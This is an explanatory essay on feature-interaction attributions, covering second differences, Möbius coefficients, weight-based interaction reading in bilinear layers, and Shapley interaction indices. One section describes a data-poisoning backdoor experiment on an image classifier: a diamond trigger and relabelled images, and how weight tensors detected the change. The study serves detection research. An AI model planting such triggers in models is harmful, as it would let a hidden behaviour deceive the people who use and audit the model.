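# Do Interaction Attributions Reveal What a Model Computes or Only What It Correlates?

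## What a feature interaction is, and what a score could be true of

Interaction attributions are scores that measure how strongly groups of input features act together on a machine-learning model's output. A feature is a single input to the model, such as a word in a sentence, a pixel in an image, or a column in a table. Researchers use these scores to explain individual predictions, look for faults in a model, and choose which interaction terms to include in a simpler model. Most methods produce post-hoc attributions, which means they estimate the scores after training, by changing the inputs and observing the output without examining the model's internals. A score obtained this way may describe the model's computation, or it may only reflect regularities in the training data.

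The idea is much older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the field trials that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran from 1843 at Rothamsted, an English agricultural station, where they tested treatments in combination. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such factorial designs give any information about interactions, because an experimenter who varies one factor at a time never sees whether its effect depends on the others.

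### When one score per feature misleads

In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two models that classify reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Scores for the joint effects of word pairs helped explain the difference. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect, although "bad" was negative by itself. The smaller network showed mostly negative joint effects, such as that of "movie" with "bad".

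Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose a model gives the sentence these sentiment scores, depending on which of the two words it contains:

| | without "bad" | with "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| without "not" | 0 | −2 |
| with "not" | −0.5 | +1 |

Many attribution methods return one number per word. The best known, the Shapley value, splits the joint part of the effect equally between the two words, which gives "not" +1.25 and "bad" −0.25. But "bad" lowers the score by 2 when "not" is absent and raises it by 1.5 when "not" is present. The value −0.25 is close to neither effect, and anyone who saw only the two Shapley values would conclude that "bad" hardly mattered.

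The same thing happens outside language. In a housing example from *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software library, longitude and latitude both receive positive scores for a San Francisco house with a predicted price of $454,000. When the pair gets its own score, latitude's score falls to almost zero, because latitude contributed almost entirely by pinning down a location together with longitude. Exclusive-or, a function that is high when exactly one of two features is on, is a starker case. Janizek and colleagues found that a standard single-feature method gave identical scores to the input with both features on and the input with both off, while the pair score distinguished the two inputs.

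### The second difference

Let f be the output as a function of two features. Write a and b for their actual values, and a₀ and b₀ for reference values to compare with. The second difference is

f(a, b) − f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b) + f(a₀, b₀).

It is easier to read when regrouped as [f(a, b) − f(a₀, b)] − [f(a, b₀) − f(a₀, b₀)]. The first bracket is the effect of changing the first feature from a₀ to a when the second feature is b, and the other bracket is the effect of the same change when the second feature is b₀. For "not" and "bad", the sum is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5.

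If a function is additive, meaning f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), its second difference is always zero, because g(a), g(a₀), h(b) and h(b₀) each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel. Conversely, if the second difference is zero for every choice of values, the function is additive. The second difference therefore captures a feature interaction, the part of the output that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

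An additive model need not be linear. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a small table in which the output falls from 100 to 90 to 70 as one feature goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and rises by 20 in every row when a second feature switches on. The table is additive even though the fall is uneven, and the second difference between the first feature's values 1 and 3 is 90 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 0. They then change the last cell from 90 to 130, which makes this second difference 40. The second difference between values 1 and 2 is still zero, so a single zero is weak evidence that two features never interact.

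The second difference also depends on the reference values. For the product xy it is (a − a₀)(b − b₀), so changing a₀ or b₀ can change its size and even its sign. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that when the reference values are averages from the data, a product term with a negative coefficient can give a positive interaction score for a row in which one feature is above its average and the other below.

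### Putting something in place of a removed feature

Real models have more than two features, so measuring an interaction between two of them requires specifying what happens to the rest. The usual tool is a value function, v(S), which assigns an output to each subset S of features when those features keep their actual values and the others are replaced. The others have to be replaced because a model built for eight features cannot run on two.

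Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common ways to replace removed features. A baseline is one fixed set of stand-in values. Marginal replacement draws values from background data without regard to the kept features, while conditional replacement draws values that are likely given the kept features. They regard this choice as often the most consequential in this family of methods. For text, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses a baseline, removing a word by setting all the numbers that represent it inside the model to zero.

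Given a value function, inclusion–exclusion isolates what each group contributes jointly. The result is the Möbius coefficient m(S), the part of v(S) that remains after subtracting the parts due to all smaller subsets. For one, two and three features it is

m(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

m(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

m(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty set, with every feature replaced. The signs alternate with the number of features left out. The line for two features is the second difference again, with the value function supplying the four outputs. Adding up the coefficients of all subsets of S, the empty one included, gives back v(S) exactly, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) sets out. Mathematicians credit the transform to Gian-Carlo Rota. Game theorists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023)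 describes it as an AND among the features, because m(S) enters the total only when every member of S is present.

For f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 4x₁x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, v(1) = 2, v(1,2) = 5, v(1,3) = 2 and v(1,2,3) = 9, and the other subsets give 0. The formulas return m(1) = 2, m(1,2) = 5 − 2 = 3 and m(1,2,3) = 9 − 5 − 2 + 2 = 4, which are the coefficients of the function. But the second difference of features 1 and 2, measured while feature 3 keeps its actual value, is 9 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 7. The extra 4 is the three-way coefficient, the amount by which the pair's interaction changes when feature 3 goes from its baseline to its actual value.

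The order of an interaction is the number of features in the group, so a pair has order two and a triple has order three. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and methods differ in which subsets they score. In an example from *Learning to Understand* (2024), "Her acting never fails to impress", a language model treats "never" and "fails" as strongly negative words, but the pair has a strongly positive Möbius coefficient.

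### Rule, function and mechanism

A Möbius coefficient is calculated exactly from a value function, but the calculation doesn't settle which of three possible things the coefficient describes.

The data-generating process is the true rule that produced the training data. In the film example, it is the way people use words. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that most negating words lower the ratings of positive words such as "good" by 0.8 to 1.0 points and raise those of negative words such as "bad" by 0.7 to 0.9. Because the direction of the shift depends on the word being negated, the interaction is in the language whether or not a given model has learned it. Usually nobody can query the true rule, but engineering offers an exception. Engineers often train a fast model to imitate a slow simulator, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026)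 describe in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, and in that case the true rule is itself a program.

The function is the trained model's mapping from inputs to outputs, on all inputs the model accepts and not just those in the data.

The mechanism is the set of internal steps by which the model gets from input to output. Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers fixed during training), and combines the results into a new list for the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. They note that input attribution identifies which inputs matter without necessarily showing how the model uses them.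 A mechanism can also be described at different levels of detail. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a complete trace of a network's arithmetic is always available and proves that the network produces the output, but it is seldom short enough to explain anything.

A small example shows how all three can differ. Two speed sensors sit on the same wheel and always agree, and their readings x₁ and x₂ fill two columns of a table. A program computes the target column by squaring the first reading, so the data-generating process is x₁², which contains no interaction. A network trained on this table could just as well learn x₁x₂ as x₁², since the two match on every row. At the row (3, 3), with a baseline of zeros, the second difference is 9 − 9 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the true rule and 9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 9 for a network that learned the product.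 Each number is correct for its own function. The two functions' outputs differ only on rows that the table never contained. If the second sensor breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 3, the rule still returns 9, but the network returns 0.

Knowing that the function is a product does not settle the mechanism. One network might contain a unit that multiplies x₁ by x₂. Another might square the sum of the readings, square their difference, and take a quarter of the gap between the two squares, because

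((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4 = x₁x₂

for all values. No step in the second network multiplies one reading by the other. Yet every second difference and every Möbius coefficient is the same for both networks, provided the replacement values are the same.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for two noisy networks, one with internal loops and one a simple chain. Both have the same output probabilities given the input, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output after the networks' response delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials.

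Trained models often differ from the rule that generated their data. Oh trained three kinds of model on noisy samples from an additive rule. A Shapley interaction score was zero for every pair of features when applied to the rule itself. When the same score was applied to the trained models, the largest spurious interaction was 4.2% of the output's standard deviation in a random forest, 3.8% in a boosted-tree model and 1.2% in a neural network. These interactions are small, but the fitted functions do contain them. Gao and Sun observe that fitted models have some interaction on nearly every pair, because the models also fit noise. They trained two models on separate rows of French motor insurance data. The second model reproduced 78% of the first model's strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of its fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region.

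This kind of replication filters out noise, but it cannot recover the true rule, because two networks could both learn the product from separate halves of the sensor table. Gao and Sun accept this limit. They count an interaction as real if the learning algorithm finds it again on new rows, even if the two features are correlated.

Interaction strengths computed from a model's learned parameters also only partly match the statistical dependence in its training data. *tensorFM* (2026) compares these strengths with mutual information, a measure of that dependence, and reports a correlation of 0.40. The paper finds strong alignment between the two rankings of interactions, but a correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in learned strengths unexplained by mutual information.

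### The question and three positions on it

The question is which of the three an interaction score describes, and on which inputs. Queries alone cannot identify the mechanism, because two mechanisms that compute the same function give the same answer to every query. They may not even identify the function. If the two sensors agree on every input tried, queries cannot distinguish x₁² from x₁x₂. Different interactions can also get the same score. Oh gives the example of an OR with both features on, where each feature makes the other unnecessary, and an AND with only one feature on, where the missing feature stops the other from having an effect. The pair score is −0.25 in both cases.

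Researchers take three main positions on where to look for feature interactions. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) proposes building networks from bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of their input element by element, so that researchers can read each layer's pairwise interactions exactly from its weights, without any data. Advocates of Shapley interaction scores, including the developers of shapiq, divide each prediction among single features and groups of features, using a rule that works on any model they can query. Advocates of Sobol indices measure an interaction by its share of the output's variance over a stated distribution of inputs.

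## The case for reading interactions from the weights

Changing a network's inputs shows how it behaves on the inputs tried. Lee Sharkey, Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and their co-authors want explanations that also hold for untried inputs. A network applies the same weights to every input, even one very unlike its training data. In the two-sensor example, a network that learned x₁² has different weights from one that learned x₁x₂, so someone able to read the weights could predict what each network would do if a sensor broke.

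Their criticism extends to much of the work that does look inside networks, because most of it records activations over a dataset and then describes patterns in them. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, object that such descriptions may fail on inputs outside the dataset, and argue that decomposing the weights raises "no concerns about data dependence". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which Sharkey co-wrote, add a reason to expect this failure. Many activation-based methods fit simple functions whose mathematical form differs from that of the network's own layers, so it is hard to use them to predict how the network will behave on a different distribution.

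### Why ordinary layers are hard to read

A standard layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes a ReLU layer's output as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication and m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that switches each number on or off. Finding m(x) requires running the layer on x to see which numbers come out positive, so the formula is circular because it explains the layer's output using that same output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues likewise observe in *Weight-based interpretability*, a plain-language account, that the only way to get a ReLU's output is to give it an input.

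The switching also makes the interaction between two features depend on other features. In a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), the second difference of x₁ and x₂ as each goes from 0 to 1 is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when x₃ = 0, so the two features don't interact. When x₃ = 1, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so they do. No single number in the weights therefore gives the interaction of x₁ and x₂, and in a unit with hundreds of inputs, that interaction can depend on all of them. Sharkey calls such layers fully nonlinear.

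A bilinear layer drops the nonlinear function and multiplies by another linear map instead:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

The factor that modifies Vx is now Wx, which is linear in the input and can be read from W. The layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies the input by itself, but Sharkey shows that its output is always a sum of contributions from pairs of features.

### A coefficient for every pair

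Take one unit of the layer, and let w and v be its rows in W and V. The unit multiplies two weighted sums, and multiplying out the brackets gives

(w·x)(v·x) = (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

Every term is a product of two inputs, and its coefficient wᵢvⱼ comes from the weights alone. The coefficients form a square matrix, wvᵀ, with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, and the unit's output is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

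Each unit has its own matrix, and stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. The entry b_aij = w_ai v_aj is the coefficient of the product of inputs i and j for unit a. In practice, another matrix usually combines the units into the layer's final outputs. This step only takes weighted sums of the unit matrices, and Pearce and colleagues include it in the tensor.

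Researchers usually want to explain one quantity, such as a classifier's score for the digit 5 or the difference between two scores. Any such quantity is a weighted sum of the outputs, and its vector of weights, u, is called an output direction. Summing the outputs' matrices with these weights gives a single matrix Q, and the quantity equals xᵀQx for every x. This step is called projecting the tensor onto u.

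Not everything in Q is a feature interaction. The diagonal entries multiply squares such as x₁², which are curved effects of single features, although Pearce and colleagues call them self-interactions. Biases, the constants that many layers add to Wx and Vx, bring in further terms. Suppose a unit computes

(x₁ + 2)(x₂ + 3) = x₁x₂ + 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 6.

To keep the same formula, researchers append a constant input of 1, so that x becomes (x₁, x₂, 1), w becomes (1, 0, 2) and v becomes (0, 1, 3). The matrix gains a row and a column. Entries that pair a feature with the constant input are linear effects of that feature, and the corner entry, 6, is the constant term. Only x₁x₂ is an interaction between features. Without biases, a bilinear layer has no linear terms and must approximate them with quadratic ones. Pearce and colleagues found that this was harmless on real tasks but not on some artificial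 ones.

### Making the matrix symmetric

The raw matrix lists x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately, although they are the same product. Reading one entry without the other can suggest an interaction that does not exist. Let w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The coefficients are:

| | x₁x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₂x₁ | x₂x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw matrix wvᵀ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| after averaging | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The unit computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂², an additive function in which x₁ and x₂ don't interact. The raw matrix still has off-diagonal entries of −1 and 1, which look like two strong interactions. Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal makes both of them zero.

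Averaging Q with its transpose never changes the function. Any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric matrix, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric one, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, for which Aᵀ = −A. Because xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes zero for every input x.

The symmetric matrix is the interaction matrix. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in the function is twice the off-diagonal entry, because that entry appears on both sides of the diagonal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a general theorem about polynomials to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function on all inputs exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal, even if their weights W and V are quite different.

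For the two sensors, the interaction matrix of x₁² has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The matrix of x₁x₂ has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Because the matrices differ, the weights of a bilinear layer show which function it computes, which the available data could not. The weights do not show that the true rule was x₁², since training could have produced either matrix.

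This exactness holds for one layer at a time. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) notes that stacking layers raises the degree of the polynomial, which can reach 2^L after L layers. The exactness also doesn't extend to the gated layers that deployed language models still mostly use, because these keep a nonlinear function on one of the two maps (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026). Switching to bilinear layers may require little extra training. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a 500-million-parameter model with bilinear layers and modified attention needed about 4% more batches of data to match the usual design's loss.

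### Eigenvectors as squared projections

An interaction matrix can be too large to read entry by entry. With 512 inputs, it contains 130,816 different pairs, and each output direction has its own matrix. Pearce and colleagues therefore look for a few directions in the input that account for most of the matrix.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues. Writing e₁, e₂ and so on for the eigenvectors, each of length one, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for their eigenvalues, the matrix is

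Q = Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

and substituting this into xᵀQx gives

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

The projection of the input onto the eigenvector, eᵢ·x, measures how far x points in that direction. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the squares of these projections, with no products of different projections. A square is never negative, so the sign of the eigenvalue alone determines whether a term raises or lowers the output.

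For the product x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. The sum of squared projections is then

½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4,

which is the identity from the two-sensor example. A product of two features appears in the eigenvectors as one positive and one negative square of equal size.

The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is still there, but it no longer appears as a product between eigenvectors because the features are now their sum and difference. The reverse happens with x₁² − x₂², which has no interaction between x₁ and x₂ but is the product of their sum and difference. An interaction matrix is exact for whichever features a researcher chooses, and that choice determines which interactions there are.

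Squaring also means that each eigenvector responds to two opposite patterns. For image inputs, an eigenvector has regions of positive and negative weight. An input that matches only the positive regions or only the negative regions produces a large square, but one that matches both produces a small square because the two parts cancel. Pearce and colleagues compare this to exclusive-or.

Dropping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero gives the closest approximation to Q possible with the number of eigenvectors kept. It also limits the error on untested inputs. If every dropped eigenvalue lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of x, for any x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds of this kind could support safety guarantees, though they do not prove any for a trained model.

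### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their classifier had a linear map from pixels to a shorter list of numbers, one bilinear layer, and a linear map to ten digit scores. Each digit's score is an output direction with its own interaction matrix, and the first linear map lets researchers display that matrix's eigenvectors as images.

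Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the lower part of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detected signs of other digits, such as an upward curve where a 5 has its top stroke. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the main eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

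To check that these patterns matter to the classifier, the researchers removed all but the largest eigenvectors and measured its accuracy again. In the 2024 version of the work, by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when they kept ten eigenvectors per digit. Retraining from different random starting weights gave nearly the same leading eigenvectors. Their cosine similarity was 0.8 to 0.9 in the later paper, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The classifier therefore relies on the main patterns, and they recur across training runs.

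The same terms also explain individual predictions. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The classifier got it right because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 much less than they suppressed 6 or 8. A score that counted only the strokes supporting a 5 would not have shown why the classifier chose it.

Pearce and colleagues also used the weights to find behaviour that ordinary test images would rarely reveal. When they trained a classifier without adding noise to the images, some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the border, where fewer than 1% of images have any ink. They used these eigenvectors to calculate patterns to add to the border, without running the model. The patterns caused more errors than shuffled versions did, and they pushed the classifier towards the digit whose eigenvector they came from. This fairly directly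 supports the claim about unfamiliar inputs, since the researchers used the weights to predict how the classifier would respond to images unlike its training data.

### A task with a known rule

Strokes that look clear are weak evidence by themselves, because people can see meaning in many patterns. A better test uses a model whose training labels follow a rule that researchers can check their interpretation against. In 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper labelled MNIST images with a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network.

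In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn reported that an image belongs to one class if it is very similar to a particular image of a 1 or to the inverse of that image, with light and dark swapped, and to the other class otherwise. To find this out, they ran the dataset through the network, plotted the activations of a layer of 200 units, generated images that excite each unit, and used a clue image that Casper had supplied. They sorted the units into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its inverse and 121 that do nothing. Their reconstructed rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

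Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network, which has ordinary nonlinear functions, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They used the difference between its two class scores as the output direction. One eigenvalue was large and positive, the others were close to zero, and the eigenvector of the large one was a picture of the target image. The model squares the match between an input and this eigenvector, so the result is large for both the target and its inverse, which matches with the opposite sign. A negative bias set the threshold. Two weaker eigenvectors sharpened the boundary between the classes to suit the training images, and they vanished when the researchers regularised the model more strongly to discourage it from fitting such details.

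This experiment connects the weights to the data-generating process as well as to the function. The large eigenvector matches the true rule, and the weak ones are parts of the function that the rule doesn't contain. However, this is a favourable case, because a rule that puts both extremes of a similarity scale in one class is almost exactly a squared projection with a threshold, the form that the eigendecomposition always produces. The researchers also knew the answer in advance. A rule with a different shape could spread over many eigenvectors and be much harder to recognise.

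A separate group, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), tried the approach on arithmetic in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They trained networks to add and multiply modulo 97, where the full table of correct answers is known. They report that networks with multiplicative layers recovered the structure of the true operations, whereas networks with standard nonlinear functions did not. The task has only 9,409 possible input pairs, so a researcher could also test every one. Reading the weights has a greater advantage when there are too many inputs to try.

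### A hidden trigger

One such case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images and labelling all of those as 9. The model learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as 9. It still scored 81% on clean test images, so that score did not reveal the backdoor.

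The researchers saved copies of the model before and after the backdoor and compared them in several ways. Each method got a score for how much more alike two copies were when both came from the same side of the change than when they came from opposite sides:

| What the researchers compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Symmetric tensors | 0.24 |
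| Symmetric tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the clearest separation, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Among the methods that don't, the tensors did best, and they also showed which digit the attack had targeted. Comparing raw weights did worse, partly because weights can change without changing the function they compute, a problem that symmetrisation solves.

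The experiment supports reading interactions from the weights, within limits. The researchers had a copy of the model from before the attack, which an auditor given only the finished model would lack. They detected a change but did not reconstruct the diamond. Their comparison also weights the differences between two tensors as if inputs came from a standard Gaussian distribution. The coefficients of a bilinear layer hold for every input, but a single number for their size or importance depends on which inputs are assumed to be likely.

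### Interactions inside language models

In a language model, the inputs to a bilinear layer are activations, and a single activation seldom has a clear meaning. If the model has only one layer, researchers can still trace interactions back to words. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained a one-layer transformer, the usual design for language models, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Transformers use attention heads to carry information from earlier words to the current position. The researchers looked up which combinations of an earlier word and the current one most favour a quotation mark as the next word. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon. They found this pattern without searching any text for examples. However, whether the head attends to the verb in a given sentence still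 depends on the sentence.

For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train it on activations recorded from a dataset to reproduce each list accurately using only a few directions at a time. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions back together. The directions often correspond to recognisable things, such as negation or mentions of food. Researchers call them features, so "feature" here means a direction in the activations rather than a single input. The autoencoders in the experiment described next used dictionaries four times as large as the list of activations and allowed 30 features at a time.

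Because a bilinear layer is quadratic, its weights give the interactions of these features too. If the input is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, then

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (dᵢᵀQdⱼ),

and dᵢᵀQdⱼ is the interaction of features i and j. To explain a feature in the layer's output, the researchers take that feature's encoder direction as the output direction u.

#### The negation circuit

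Pearce and colleagues applied this to a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. In one layer they found an output feature that is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't" and makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to follow. They call it the not-good feature. A second output feature, not-bad, points in almost exactly the opposite direction and makes words such as "bad" and "sad" more likely.

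The strongest interactions for not-good pair input features that are active on negating words with input features that make negative words more likely to come next. Features from the two groups have strong positive interactions with each other, but their diagonal entries are negligible, so neither group activates not-good by itself. When both are present, the layer reverses the expected sentiment from negative to positive. The paper compares this to an AND gate.

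The eigenvalues have the same form as those of a simple product, with one at 0.62, another at −0.66, and the rest much smaller. A sentiment feature alone activates both main eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel because the eigenvalues have opposite signs. Adding a negation feature shifts the input towards the positive eigenvector, which raises the output. The product x₁x₂ behaves this way when x₂ goes from zero to a positive number.

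The researchers then predicted the feature's activation from these two eigenvectors alone. The prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Squaring these correlations gives 44% and 58% of the variance, so the two eigenvectors capture much of the feature's behaviour, but the smaller ones also contribute a good deal. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand, so it shows that a trained language model can contain a legible interaction of this kind, but not how common such interactions are.

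#### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues approximated the output features of one layer in each of three models: the TinyStories transformer and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. With one eigenvector per feature, the approximation's correlation with the true activation averaged about 0.65. With two, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. Two squared projections therefore describe fairly well when a typical feature is strongly active, even though an interaction matrix could in principle need hundreds.

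These correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active. The researchers excluded the other inputs because small, noisy values dominate there, and they report generally lower correlations on them. The survey therefore shows how well a few eigenvectors predict the strength of an active feature, which is easier than predicting whether the feature will be active.

The results also depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. In a separate test on the largest model, the researchers trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

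| Training time (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights did not change, and the five autoencoders were nearly equal on the usual measure of reconstruction error, yet the interactions looked far simpler with the last autoencoder than with the first. Longer training may have brought the dictionary closer to the features that the layer uses, and the steady rise is consistent with that. But the dictionary is learned from recorded activations, and Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on data as a limitation of their method. In a deep language model, the weights give exact coefficients for any pair of features, but the choice of features still depends on the dataset.

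## The case for Shapley interaction scores

Researchers compute Shapley interaction scores from a model's outputs, so they need neither access to the weights nor the particular kind of layer required to read interactions from weights exactly. Advocates of these scores treat a model as its input–output behaviour, so they count two networks that return the same output for every input as the same model, even if their layers differ. On this view, explaining a prediction means accounting for how the output changes as features are removed, and an explanation is complete if it gives the right output for every subset of the features.

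Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, adopt this standard explicitly. They count an explanation as faithful if it reproduces the network's output on every masked version of an input, in which baseline values replace some of the features. They add that they are studying how the network's output depends on its input (the function, in the terms used earlier), not the causes at work in the data.

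The approach applies to any architecture. The *shapiq* software (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) computes the same scores for tree ensembles, image models and language models. It can also score groups of training examples by how much they jointly improve a model's accuracy, since the method needs only a number for each subset.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a payment among players who earn it together. For a model, the features are the players, and the value function v(S) gives the payment for each subset S of features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it joins the features already present, averaged over every order in which the features could join.

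It is the only score for single features that satisfies four axioms:

- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that change the output of every subset equally get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none.

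The reason is short. Take a value function that is 1 when every feature in a set T is present and 0 otherwise, which is an AND over T. Features outside T never change the output, so they get zero. Features in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and these must add up to 1. Each therefore gets 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of features in T. Every value function is a constant plus a sum of such ANDs, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient, so linearity settles all other cases:

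φ(i) = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over every set T that contains i.

This is why "not" and "bad" each received half of their joint effect of 3.5.

The axioms extend naturally to groups. For example, any group that contains a dummy feature gets zero. But as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap*, the extended axioms no longer determine the scores. Suppose an analyst wants scores for single features and pairs, and the value function is an AND over three features. By symmetry, each feature gets the same score a and each pair the same score b. Efficiency then gives 3a + 3b = 1, which holds for a = 1/3 and b = 0, but also for a = 0 and b = 1/3. An explanation that stops at pairs has to divide the three-way effect among single features and pairs, and the four axioms don't determine how.

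### Four ways to score a group

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a pair, it averages the second difference over all subsets of the other features, with the same total weight for each subset size. Written with Möbius coefficients, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) do in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, the score of a group S is

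I(S) = Σ m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every set T that contains S.

Grabisch and Roubens obtained a unique index by adding a recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal one feature's Shapley value when the other feature is present minus its Shapley value when the other is absent. Scores for larger groups follow from smaller ones in the same way, so the Shapley value determines them all. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the scores of single features already add up to the whole change in output before the group scores are added. For "not" and "bad" the total is 1.25 − 0.25 + 3.5 = 4.5, although the two words together changed the output by only 1.

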